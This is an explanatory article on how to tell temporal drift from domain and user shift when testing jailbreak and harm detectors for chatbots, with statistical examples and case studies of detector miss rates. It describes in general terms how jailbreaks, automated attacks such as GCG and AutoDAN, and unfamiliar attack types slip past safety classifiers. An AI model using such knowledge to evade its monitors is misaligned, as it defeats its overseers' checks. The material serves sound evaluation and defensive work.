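# Separating temporal drift from population shift in AI safety tests

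## What these tests measure and what can shift

Companies that run chatbots usually pair the model with a detector, a smaller classifier that scores each prompt, and sometimes each reply, for signs of harm. One of its main targets is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model past its safety training. Before release, developers measure how many harmful prompts the detector misses in a set of labelled examples. Those examples come from a particular period, range of topics and group of people, and the prompts that arrive after release come from different ones. A generalization test checks whether a system that behaves safely on one set of data still does so on data that differ in a stated way. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

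Suppose a developer validates a jailbreak detector on prompts that English-speaking hobbyists typed in 2025, mostly about games and fiction. The detector misses 4% of the attacks. A year later, the chatbot has business customers in forty countries, who use it for contracts and customer mail. The developer collects a new test set, adjusts the detector to keep the same false alarm rate, and finds that it now misses 12%. The increase could be due to the passage of time, the subject matter or the users. Attackers may have invented new tricks since 2025. Attacks may be harder to detect in long business documents than in short chats. Or the detector may never have worked in Portuguese, in which case it would have missed Portuguese attacks in 2025 too, had the developer tested any.

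### Three axes: time, domain and users

A test can change three axes: the time period, the domain and the user population. Each term below describes change along one axis while the other two stay the same. Temporal drift is change associated with calendar time. Domain shift is change in subject matter, task or platform. Population shift is change in who uses or attacks the system.

The survey by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, supplies a convenient notation. Let X be the input (here a prompt), Y the right label (harmful or harmless), and E the environment the data came from. A shift between a source environment s and a target environment t means that

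P(X, Y | E = s) ≠ P(X, Y | E = t).

E is only an index, so the inequality doesn't specify how the two environments differ. One can separate the axes by writing each environment as a triple (time, domain, users). Temporal drift then changes only the time entry, whereas the developer in the invented case changed all three.

Real data sets come close to changing one entry at a time, but seldom do so completely. For time, Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, used 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors taken between 1905 and 2013. Pose and framing are largely standard, while hair and clothing change by the decade, and classifiers trained to tell male from female portraits lose accuracy as the gap in years grows. For domain, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built misuse detectors at Google DeepMind to spot requests for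 help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds using ordinary prompts unrelated to code, then tested on ordinary coding prompts from the same Google product. People who ask about code are presumably a somewhat different group, so the users changed a little as well. For users, Anthropic (2026) sampled one week of traffic to its Claude models, 5 to 12 February, and compared people by how long they had used the product. It found that experienced users attempted higher-value tasks and got successful responses more often.

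Each axis describes where data came from, not how the text differs. This is easy to forget with "domain", which Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, called an overloaded term because researchers use it for topic, genre, medium and even writers' demographics. The later survey *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020) takes up Plank's alternative, a "variety space" with many fuzzy dimensions, including sentence length and annotator bias, in which every corpus is a sample from a region. Three axes describe such a space only coarsely, and some of what they leave out matters. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a classifier to tell which of 18 data sets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Attack detectors can exploit the same differences between data sets. Fomin's detector reached an AUC (the chance that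 a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt) of 0.996 on prompts from data sets it had trained on, and 0.912 on data sets it had never seen.

In live traffic, the users and the topics they ask about tend to change together over time. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the share of users with typically feminine names, among those whose names could be classified, rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Topics also changed over this period. Chatterji et al. report in *How people use ChatGPT* that non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of all usage. An early and a late sample of ChatGPT prompts therefore differ in users and topics as well as date. When these changes always occur together in the data, they are confounded, and a single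 comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

A separate vocabulary describes what changed in the data, whatever the origin. It rests on the two ways of factoring a joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y).

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines each kind of shift as a change in one factor of the joint distribution P(X, Y). In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same, so the mix of prompts changes but each prompt keeps its correct label. In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same, so attacks become more or less common, but the distribution of prompts within each class, attack or harmless, does not change. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same prompt now has a different correct label.

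Any axis can produce any of these. The examples in the table are illustrations, not findings.

| What moves | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | New slang and product names enter the prompts | A jailbreak goes viral and attacks multiply | A harmless phrase becomes code for a drug sale |
| Domain | Contracts replace game chat | A security forum draws more attacks than a recipe assistant | Asking for a customer's address is routine in a delivery tool and harmful in a public chatbot |
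| Users | Prompts arrive in Portuguese instead of English | Paying business accounts include fewer attackers | A question about lethal doses comes from nurses, then from people in crisis |

There is also evidence about drift over time. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the decline on the portraits to both covariate and concept shift. In a corpus of scientific abstracts, they describe changes in terminology (covariate shift) and in the mix of subject categories (label shift). They add that these types of shift rarely occur alone.

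The user row deserves a closer look, because a population can produce concept shift without anyone in it changing. Suppose the traffic is a mixture of groups, with group i making up a share αᵢ. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* lists a change in those shares as a type of its own, sub-population shift. The pooled relation between prompt and label is

P(y | x) = Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x) pᵢ(y | x) / Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x).

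If the groups differ in pᵢ(y | x), changing their shares of the user population changes P(y | x). Suppose hobbyists and technicians are equally likely to ask for a router's default password, but 40% of the hobbyists who ask mean to break into someone else's network, compared with 5% of the technicians. If hobbyists are 80% of users, the request is harmful 33% of the time (0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05). If they are 20%, it is harmful 12% of the time.

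That example assumes a label that depends on the sender's intent. If annotators judge only the text, by a fixed rule, P(Y | X) cannot change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assume that the label of a given prompt in their collection of dated jailbreaks stays fixed, while P(X) and P(Y) may change over time. They still call what they observe "concept drift", as security researchers often do, but by the definitions above it is covariate shift, label shift or a mixture.

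The three types of shift also overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tabulates which distributions change under each type, and label shift changes P(Y | X) as well, which follows from Bayes' rule. For example, a wording might appear in 20% of attacks and 1% of harmless prompts. A prompt with that wording is then an attack about 17% of the time when attacks are 1% of traffic, and about 69% of the time when they are 10%. Label shift differs from the other types in that P(X | Y) stays the same, which makes it possible to correct for.

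*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows the practical difference with a classifier that may decline to answer. When out-of-scope queries rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of the old decision rule fell to 0.753. Reweighting the old data to match the new proportions exactly brought precision back to 0.935, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of queries. Concept shift with unchanged inputs could not be fixed this way because it leaves no trace in the inputs, so someone had to supply fresh labels. The size of a concept shift can also be hard to define. The usual definitions compare P(Y | X) at the same X in both data sets, and *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that they fail where the two sets do not share inputs, as with hobbyists' game chat and Portuguese contracts.

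### Misses and false alarms

A detector scores each prompt and flags those that score above a threshold. The false negative rate is the share of harmful prompts that it misses, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives. A detector that flags every prompt has a false negative rate of zero, so that rate means little without the false positive rate. Researchers therefore fix the false positive rate, often at 1% or 0.1%, and report the resulting false negative rate.

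To do so they score a set of harmless calibration prompts and place the threshold where only the permitted share exceeds it. That threshold may not give the same false positive rate on other prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 curated instructions and then ran the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the language model it was applied to. On Llama-2 it flagged 23.6%, and with that threshold it caught 96.5% of attacks, averaged over twelve families. When the researchers reset the threshold on real users' prompts, the false positive rate fell to 5.4% and the detector caught 57.0% of attacks. Even a small change in the false positive rate can go with a large change in detection. For one family of attacks on the same model,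 detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

So a generalization test has to state what happened to the threshold. If the tester leaves it alone, both error rates can move, and the result describes what the deployed system would do on the new data. If the tester resets it on new harmless prompts, the change in misses describes how well the detector still separates attacks from everything else. Looking only at misses under an old threshold can be badly misleading. *CyberCane* (2026) calibrated phishing detectors for 1% false alarms on two established mail corpora and ran them on mail from a 2025 collection. The conventional detectors still caught at least 98% of the phishing, but they flagged 20% to 23% of the legitimate mail. (Period and source changed together there, so the figures do not show which one did the damage.)

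Ordinary accuracy would hide most of this, because attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 prompts in a million are attacks. A detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate, while one with a false positive rate of 1% blocks about 10,000 harmless prompts and catches at most 100 attacks. Developers therefore aim for very low false positive rates. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) say that refusing 0.38% of production traffic had limited the usefulness of Anthropic's earlier safeguard, and report 0.05% for its successor. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by weighting the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

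The miss rate is also uncertain when attacks are rare. A detector that misses 2 attacks out of 50 has a measured miss rate of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 14%. The jump from 4% to 12% in the invented case could be noise if the first test set held only 50 attacks.

### Fixed and retrained detectors

A fixed detector keeps the parameters it had when its training ended, while a retrained one is updated on new data at intervals. If a fixed detector's performance drops, the drop reflects how far the data have moved since training. In a retrained detector, a drop reflects changes in the data that the updates did not keep up with. Holzinger and Colletti show both cases in one grid, where entry (i, j) is the performance on period j of a model trained on everything up to period i. Each row shows how one fixed model performs in later periods, and the diagonal shows how a model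 performs when it is retrained every period. Piet and colleagues compared a fixed jailbreak detector with one they retrained weekly. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed 4.2% of attacks and the retrained one missed 0.3%.

Resetting the threshold without retraining is an intermediate case, and reports of "the same detector over time" do not always make clear which of these the developers did. The chatbot may also change. Anthropic's February sample coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. If a detector reads a model's internal activations, as the Gemini detectors do, replacing the model changes the detector's input even if users' messages stay exactly the same.

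Jailbreaks change in response to defences, whereas hairstyles did not change to defeat a portrait classifier. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as typical for adversaries to develop new attacks against defences that used to work, and Piet and colleagues describe successful jailbreaks evolving as providers train their models against the known ones. Deploying safeguards therefore causes part of the temporal drift in a safety test, and data from before a detector's release cannot contain the attacks that people will write against it. Neither the jailbreak collection of Piet and colleagues nor the tests of Tehabsim and colleagues cover such attacks, because both groups assume an attacker who does not adapt to the detector.

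Such responses can also involve either temporal drift or population shift. If the same attackers return a month later with a new trick, the change is temporal drift, whereas an old trick reaching a new group of people is population shift. The detector may miss the old trick only because the newcomers write in another language.

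## Why one comparison cannot say which shift caused a failure

Two axes, period and users, are enough to show the problem. Another invented detector is tested in a single domain, with its false positive rate reset to 1% for each test. It misses 2% of attacks from the old period and old users, and 9% of attacks from the new period and new users. Both test sets are large enough to make sampling error negligible. Period and users can combine in four ways, called cells, and the developer has measured only two of them. The table shows two different sets of invented values for the other two cells.

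| | Old period, old users | New period, old users | Old period, new users | New period, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only time matters | 2% | 9% | 2% | 9% |
| Both matter | 2% | 3% | 4% | 9% |

Both rows fit what the developer measured. If only time matters, everyone may have picked up a new trick, and the newcomers are no harder to screen than anyone else. If both matter, the new period alone adds 1 point and the new users alone add 2, but together they add 7. The extra 4 points are the interaction, the part of a joint effect that remains after subtracting the effect of each change alone. An interaction could arise if the new trick is hard to detect mainly in the newcomers' language.

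Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, define the interaction for any experiment with two two-valued factors as

Y(11) − Y(10) − Y(01) + Y(00),

where Y(10) is the average outcome with only the first factor switched on. That gives 9 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 4 points if both matter and 9 − 9 − 2 + 2 = 0 if only time does. The developer knows only the 9 and the 2. Larger test sets would pin those two numbers down further and say nothing about the middle terms.

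Whether the two shifts interact also depends on the scale. Suppose the miss rates in the unseen cells were 3% for the new period alone and 6% for the new users alone. Adding their increases of 1 and 4 points to the original 2% gives 7%, which leaves an interaction of 2 points in the observed 9%. On a ratio scale there is no interaction, because the new period multiplies the miss rate by 1.5, the new users multiply it by 3, and 2% × 1.5 × 3 = 9%.

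Even with all four cells measured, the question "how much did time contribute?" can have several right answers. In the row where both matter, the new period adds 1 point among old users and 5 among new ones. Zhao and Ding treat the overall effect of a factor as a weighted average of such conditional effects and show that common ways of coding the same regression imply different weights, so two analysts with identical data could report 1 point and 3 points for time. Zhao and Ding suggest choosing weights to match the population of interest. If a third of next year's users will be newcomers, the effect of time is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 5, or about 2.3 points. Equal weights give 3 points to time and 4 to users. The Shapley value, a rule for dividing a total among its causes, splits the 7 points the same way.

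### Seven effects and one difference

With time, domain and users all in play, each old or new, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. Starting from the all-old cell, seven effects account for the differences: three single effects (t, d and u), three pairwise interactions (td, tu and du) and one three-way interaction (tdu). A test that compares all-old data with all-new data supplies one equation for them:

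M(all new) − M(all old) = t + d + u + td + tu + du + tdu,

where M is the miss rate. One can choose almost any values for six of the unknowns, and the seventh will make the sum come out right. The only limit is that every cell has to stay between 0% and 100%. A fourth two-valued axis, such as the version of the chatbot, would raise the count to fifteen.

*Factorial Designs at Two Levels* (Rocke, 2026) includes a worked example of an experiment on temperature and two other factors, C and K, with results for all eight combinations of low and high settings. The outcome was 60 with every factor low and 80 with every factor high. Raising temperature alone added 12, while raising C alone subtracted 6 and raising K alone subtracted 8. The pairwise interactions were 2 for temperature with C, 19 for temperature with K and −1 for C with K, and the three-way interaction was 2. These effects add up to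 the difference of 20. The largest is the interaction between temperature and K. With C low, raising temperature adds 12 when K is low and 31 when K is high. Someone who compared only the all-low and all-high runs would see a gain of 20 and could not tell that raising K alone lowers the outcome.

Measuring some of the missing cells helps only partly. Pashley and Bind (2019), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, discuss studies in which some combinations are so rare that nobody has data on them. Their example is the effect of exposure to four pesticides on body mass index. With three factors, a standard half-size design uses four of the eight cells. For a safety test, these could be new period only, new domain only, new users only, and all three new. The same calculation then gives both the effect of users and the interaction between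 time and domain, so the tester has to assume that one of them is zero.

A regression can include that kind of assumption without the tester noticing. Pashley and Bind warn that additive models implicitly fill in missing combinations. Suppose that both time and users matter in the invented example, and that the tester has measured every combination except new users in the old period. A model without an interaction term fills in 9 − 3 + 2 = 8% for that combination, when the right value is 4%. The estimated effect of the new users is then 6 percentage points in both periods.

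### Time as a stand-in for other causes

A fixed detector gives the same results on last year's prompts as it did last year, provided that its threshold and any model whose activations it reads haven't changed, and that scoring involves no randomness. So if its miss rate rose between two periods, the cause must be something that differed between them, not the passage of time itself.

Rescoring the old prompts is also an easy check. If their scores have changed, some part of the system has changed, and the new data don't fully explain the failure. If the scores are the same but the miss rate is different, the labels have changed, perhaps because the company rewrote its policy and annotators relabeled the old prompts.

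Social scientists have long held a similar view of time. In *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, Fosse and Winship (2019) treat calendar period as an indicator of other, often unmeasured, causes. They read "period affects political alienation" as shorthand for the claim that conditions such as the unemployment rate and who is president vary with period and change people's attitudes. For a jailbreak detector, the equivalent causes are attack techniques, news events, model releases and the provider's policies.

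What people ask about can change within days. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and that they dropped sharply on the 16th. Personal conversations made up about 35% of chats on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Two samples taken a few days apart could therefore differ considerably, and a tester who labelled them "old" and "new" would be measuring differences caused by the tax deadline or the day of the week.

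Over longer periods, several causes of change overlap. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic saw coursework fall from 19% to 12% of conversations on its consumer product, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The company attributes part of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays. It also says that a rise in sign-ups brought in more casual users, and that coding work was moving to its developer interface.

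Attributing a failure to time is useful only once someone names a mechanism, because each mechanism implies different results. If a technique posted online in March caused the extra misses, they should begin in March and be concentrated in prompts that use it. If the cause is seasonal, the misses should fade and return a year later. If a new chatbot release changed what a detector reads, running the same prompts through the old release should bring back the old miss rate.

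### Join date, length of use and calendar date

A population of users changes as people join, gain experience and leave. If misses rise, a tester may want to know whether the cause is that newer users differ from earlier ones or that everyone has had longer to practise. An average over all users can be misleading even about the direction of change. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) found that the average Reddit comment became 16% shorter between 2009 and 2013, yet comments by people who had joined in 2007, 2008 or 2009 grew 6% to 10% longer over the same years. The overall average fell because later joiners wrote shorter comments and came in much larger numbers.

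Splitting users by join date removes that error and leaves another ambiguity. The early joiners may have written more because they had been on Reddit longer, or because something about the site changed for everyone. (Departures do not explain it, since people who wrote long comments tended to leave sooner.) The trouble is that

join date + length of use = calendar date.

Someone who joined a chatbot service in January 2025 and has used it for 18 months must be writing in July 2026. Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem. Here, length of use corresponds to age, calendar date to period and join date to cohort.

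This problem already affects research on chatbot users. Anthropic's finding that experienced users succeed more often rests on a single week of conversations. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. The gap was 3 points within the same narrow tasks, and 4 with further controls such as model and country. These users may have learned by practice, but early adopters may also be more technical, or people for whom Claude worked badly may have stopped using it. Within one week, length of use determines the join date, so no control for task or country can separate practice from being an early adopter. Anthropic expects to isolate the explanations more cleanly over time. Following the same accounts would help account for the people who leave. For those who stay, length of use would still equal the current date minus the join date,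 so the effects of practice, joining early and changes over time would remain hard to separate.

Let a be length of use, p calendar date and c join date, all in years, and suppose each has a straight-line effect on the miss rate:

M = μ + αa + πp + γc.

Since a − p + c = 0, one can add s(a − p + c) to the right-hand side for any number s without changing M. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* uses this step to obtain the general solution:

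M = μ + (α + s)a + (π − s)p + (γ + s)c.

Every value of s fits the data equally well. Putting a + c in place of p shows what the data do settle:

M = μ + (α + π)a + (γ + π)c.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the miss rate rises by 3 points a year among people who joined at the same time (α + π = 3). At equal lengths of use, it is 1 point higher for each later year of joining (γ + π = 1). Only these two sums can be estimated, and all three rows below are consistent with them.

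| Points per year | Length of use (α) | Calendar date (π) | Join date (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New techniques reach everyone | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Mostly practice | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Practice and worse newcomers | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Each row gives a miss rate 7 points above the starting level for someone who joined in year 1 and writes in year 3, after two years of use. Collecting more data does not solve the problem. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* points out that it remains in studies that follow several cohorts for years, and even when researchers observe the whole population.

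Researchers can still estimate the sum γ + π, though not its two parts. Rosenberg and Miranda-Filho (2024), in *Advances in statistical methods for cancer surveillance research*, call this sum the "net drift". They also advise always examining the trend within each age group, since trends differ by age whenever cohort effects are present. Fosse and Winship add that the model's predictions, including straight-line forecasts, are the same for every s, so a developer can forecast next year's misses, if the trends continue, without knowing which of the three is responsible. Developers can also estimate departures from a straight line, but they cannot attribute slow, steady trends to one of the three. For example, if misses jump in one month for all join dates at once, the jump is an effect of the calendar date.

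Luo and Hodges (2019), in *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations*, doubt that even the curved parts can be cleanly separated. If p is the calendar date and a is the length of use, the join date is p − a, and its square, p² − 2pa + a², contains an interaction between p and a. Attributing that term to the join date assumes that calendar date and length of use don't interact. They propose defining a cohort effect as this interaction. In a safety test, a new jailbreak that raised misses equally among new and long-time users would then count as a calendar effect, while one that only new users took up would count as a cohort effect. The model can be estimated, but it measures something different from what the three slopes were meant to measure.

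To estimate the slopes themselves, the tester has to add an assumption from outside the data. According to Fosse and Winship, the most common choice is to leave out one of the three variables, sometimes without saying so. This sets the variable's whole effect to zero, but the tester can check only the curved part of that assumption, because only that part can be estimated from the data. Another choice is to assume that two neighbouring groups are alike, such as users in their second and third months. This fixes all three slopes, and even a small error in the assumption can make them very inaccurate. Fosse and Winship are just as wary of general-purpose statistical methods. One popular hierarchical model tends to push the slope for join date towards zero, whatever the subject.

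They prefer to measure the causes. A study of women's employment replaced the calendar year with the unemployment rate, and a jailbreak study might use the number of known attack techniques in place of the date. This works if the count captures everything that matters about the date and does not rise in a straight line over time, which would bring back the original problem. More generally, if testers can measure all the causes behind any one of the three variables, they can estimate the effects of all three.

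The least demanding option is to accept a range. In the invented case, suppose that attackers do not get worse with practice (α ≥ 0), time does not make attacks easier to catch (π ≥ 0), and later joiners are no easier to screen than earlier ones (γ ≥ 0). Then π lies between 0 and 1, and α between 2 and 3, so practice accounts for at least two of the three points a year. Fosse and Winship report that similar assumptions about age and the crack epidemic gave nearly exact estimates for US homicide rates. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) uses the method to check a hierarchical model.

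How believable the range is depends on how well someone knows the subject. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) gives the example of a steady calendar trend towards the Democrats that is exactly cancelled because people become more Republican with age and each cohort is more Republican than the last. Nothing observable changes, which raises the question of what it would mean to say that the trend exists. The comment treats a calendar trend of zero as more sensible in this case than an age trend of zero. A flat miss rate could result from the same kind of cancellation, if attackers improve while later cohorts contain fewer of them.

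### Attacks and users with no earlier counterpart

Some cells are empty because nobody collected the data, but others can't be filled because the data never existed. If Portuguese speakers were using the chatbot in 2025, their prompts may still be in the logs, but someone who joined in 2026 left no prompts from 2025. Similarly, in the Reddit study's table of comment length by year and join date, each group's cells are blank for the years before it joined.

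Attacks can be missing in the same way. Comparing two data sets requires overlap, meaning that the same kinds of input occur in both. A technique invented in 2026 has no 2025 counterpart, and neither does an attack on a feature that did not exist in 2025. Anthropic's June report says that most use of Claude a year earlier was conversational, whereas sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Attacks hidden in such sessions would have few earlier equivalents.

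A tester can still work out how much of a failure comes from attacks outside the overlap. Suppose a fifth of the attacks in the new test set use techniques absent from the old one. The detector misses 33% of these and 3% of the rest, so the overall miss rate is again 0.2 × 33 + 0.8 × 3 = 9%. The old rate was 2%, so attacks using the absent techniques account for 0.2 × (33 − 2) = 6.2 points of the 7-point increase, and the rest account for 0.8 × (3 − 2) = 0.8 points.

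Knowing that the detector misses new techniques doesn't tell the tester whether the passage of time or the change in users caused the failure. If old and new users both try the techniques, the tester can compare the two groups within the new period. If only new users try them, the data don't show how often the detector would miss the same techniques if old users tried them. To find out, the tester would have to write such prompts or find old users willing to try the techniques.

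## Jailbreak and hate-speech detectors tested across time

Piet and colleagues built JailbreaksOverTime, a dated collection of prompts, to vary the date while holding users and subject matter constant, and they partly succeeded. It contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. The researchers trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. The share of that rise due to temporal drift depends on where the prompts came from.

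### Real exploits, simulated attackers

Each attack in the collection combines a harmful request with a reusable exploit meant to make a chatbot drop its restrictions. About 3,000 of the attacks use exploits from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted exploits and voted on whether they worked. The researchers used 188 archived snapshots of the site to estimate each exploit's net votes on each day, then simulated ten attacks a day. Each simulated attacker was equally likely to be a novice or an experienced user. Novices picked an exploit with probability proportional to its net votes v, while experienced users picked with probability proportional to dv/dt, the rate at which the votes were growing.

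Roughly 900 more attacks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of posts from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. The researchers relabelled this collection by hand. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a set of people's conversations with a public chatbot.

Most exploits came without a harmful request, so the researchers randomly assigned each a different one. The exceptions are 72 JailbreakHub prompts that already contained a request and 54 jailbreaks found in WildChat, together about 3% of the attacks. Because of the random assignment, the subject of the other attacks can change over time only by chance. The mix of novice and experienced attackers also stays at 50/50. The main change within the JailbreakChat portion is therefore temporal drift in which exploits are popular.

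However, the control for users is weaker than it appears. The simulation keeps the user mix constant, but the votes came from real visitors. If different people visited the site in November than in March, the votes would reflect their different tastes.

The way Piet and colleagues dated the exploits probably exaggerates the drift. They treated the day an exploit had the most net votes as its first day in circulation and discarded its earlier votes. They also dropped 18 JailbreakHub prompts that used an exploit before its assigned date. In real traffic, some of those exploits would have appeared during the first month, and the detector could have learned them.

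Another possible cause is the mix of sources. JailbreakChat supplies ten attacks every day, but the JailbreakHub prompts arrive on whatever dates people posted them, so their share can change from month to month. Suppose the detector always misses 1% of JailbreakChat attacks and 15% of JailbreakHub attacks. If JailbreakHub's share grew from 5% to 30%, the overall miss rate would go from 1.7% to 5.2% with no drift inside either source. (These are invented numbers. The published rates pool the sources.)

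Attacks and benign prompts also come from different sites, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the sites apart, which Fomin's experiments suggest is easy. WildChat's users and topics may also have changed during 2023. If its benign prompts came to look more like attacks, holding the false positive rate at 0.1% would require a higher threshold, and the detector would miss more attacks over time even if the attacks stayed the same. The threshold also depends on very few prompts, since a month contains about 2,000 benign prompts and 0.1% of those is two.

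The most serious weakness may be the small number of exploits. Only 76 underlie the 3,000 JailbreakChat samples, and two of those were never sampled, so the rest appear about 40 times each on average. A few dominate at any given time. If a single undetected exploit made up 5% of one month's attacks, it would add 5 points to that month's miss rate, nearly the whole increase. The reported interval of plus or minus 2 points for the fixed detector's average over the full period comes from repeating the experiment with ten random seeds. It doesn't cover the possibility that another year would have produced a different set of exploits. Miss rates broken down by exploit and by source would resolve much of this uncertainty.

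### Retraining and new kinds of attack

Piet and colleagues ran their weekly retraining in two versions, one using correct human labels for everything that had arrived and the other using the detector's own predictions as labels. Starting from a month of human-labelled data, both versions reached the 0.3% false negative rate mentioned earlier, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Starting from only a week of labelled data, the two versions performed differently, as the false negative rates in the table show.

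| Initial labelled data | False positive rate | Never retrained | Weekly, human labels | Weekly, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One month | 0.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| One week | 0.3% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 2.7% |

In the third row, the detector retrained on its own labels did slightly worse than the one without retraining, though the one-week figures come from single runs. When the researchers retrained monthly instead of weekly, the miss rate at a 0.3% false-positive rate was 4.4%, about the same as without retraining.

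The success of self-made labels is good evidence that the change was gradual. A detector can only label next week's attacks correctly if they resemble this week's. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because retraining on recent data would also repair a change in the source mix or in the benign prompts. (Whether to retrain is a separate decision, which a later section takes up.)

Changing the type of attack hurt detection far more than the passage of nine months did. The researchers generated attacks with two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, which search for text that defeats a model's safety training. Among the attacks that drew harmful answers, the continuously retrained detector caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts. Neither method appears in the dated collection, whose attacks people wrote by hand.

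Testers can measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar attack types using data from a single period. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tests a detector for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. The detector was 100% accurate on a random 10% of its training pool that had been held back for testing. But 70.1% of those prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt, and every attack type had appeared in training. When the researchers kept three attack types out of training, the detector showed weaknesses that the random split had hidden. So a drop in performance between an old and a new test set may reflect unfamiliar attack types.

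Deployed systems face different kinds of change at once. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a deployed guardrail that went through six rounds of updates, covering three new jailbreak techniques and three categories of harm that earlier versions had not addressed. A new technique changes how people attack, whereas a new category changes the subject matter and perhaps the policy. The researchers released test sets for all six threats, so others can at least score techniques and categories separately.

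### An alarm for shift, and what sets it off

A recent benchmark has a condition called "temporal" that doesn't vary time. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, built a monitor that needs no labels. It watches a safety classifier's scores and raises an alarm when their distribution changes. For the latest 100 or 200 scores, it computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

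D = max |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|,

which is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the recent scores and that of an earlier, frozen sample. Each test stream contains 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of another kind. Across four classifiers, five kinds of shift and 800 runs, the monitor raised its alarm after the switch, and stayed quiet on a matching stream without one, 86.8% of the time.

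The "temporal" prompts are real jailbreaks from three public collections. Leong says that their onset is artificial and that this is not a chronological split. The test program reads no timestamps, and nobody has shown that the jailbreaks are newer than the classifiers' training data. At the switch, the source, the wording and the class (from harmless to harmful) all change at once. In a separate set of 20 runs with the same jailbreaks, the monitor caught 17. A perfect classifier would also set off the alarm, since its scores ought to jump when attacks arrive. Leong therefore describes the benchmark as measuring a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

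Other conditions have similar problems. One rewrites harmful prompts in Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore, to represent non-English users. Llama Guard's scores took 94 prompts on average to trigger an alarm, against 32 for DeBERTa, a smaller classifier. But the rewritten prompts make the same harmful requests, so they don't come from different people, and 20% to 30% of the examples that Leong reviewed had turned into refusals. Another condition places harmful passages inside long texts, but the program cut every text at 1,000 characters, so for two-thirds of the examples the classifiers received only the harmless surrounding text.

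The most useful result for separating causes comes from traffic without attacks. Leong calibrated the monitor for DeBERTa on one source of harmless prompts, then fed it a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. False alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture reduced them to 2.6%. A change in subject matter alone can therefore set off the alarm, so an operator cannot assume that an alarm means a new kind of attack.

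Changes in format can cause similar problems. Kramár and colleagues report that their Gemini detectors perform poorly on very long inputs and multi-turn conversations. If people's conversations get longer over the years, misses could increase even if no one uses a new technique.

### Hate speech: time or topic?

Hate-speech researchers have been running tests across time for longer than jailbreak researchers have. They usually compare a classifier's results on a random split of a data set with its results on a chronological split. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of German news comments, points out that the training and test posts in a random split come from the same period, whereas a deployed classifier has to handle future posts. Researchers then tend to attribute the difference between the two results to time.

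Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on five data sets in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. They kept the proportion of abusive posts the same in every split, so differences in that proportion can't explain the results. The table shows the loss in F1 for fine-tuned language models of similar type. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, averaged here over abusive and harmless posts.

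| Data set | Period covered | F1 points lost |
|---|---|---|
| English tweets (Waseem and Hovy) | 33 months | 16.9 |
| Italian tweets | 26 months | 9.7 |
| Spanish tweets | 10 months | 0.8 |
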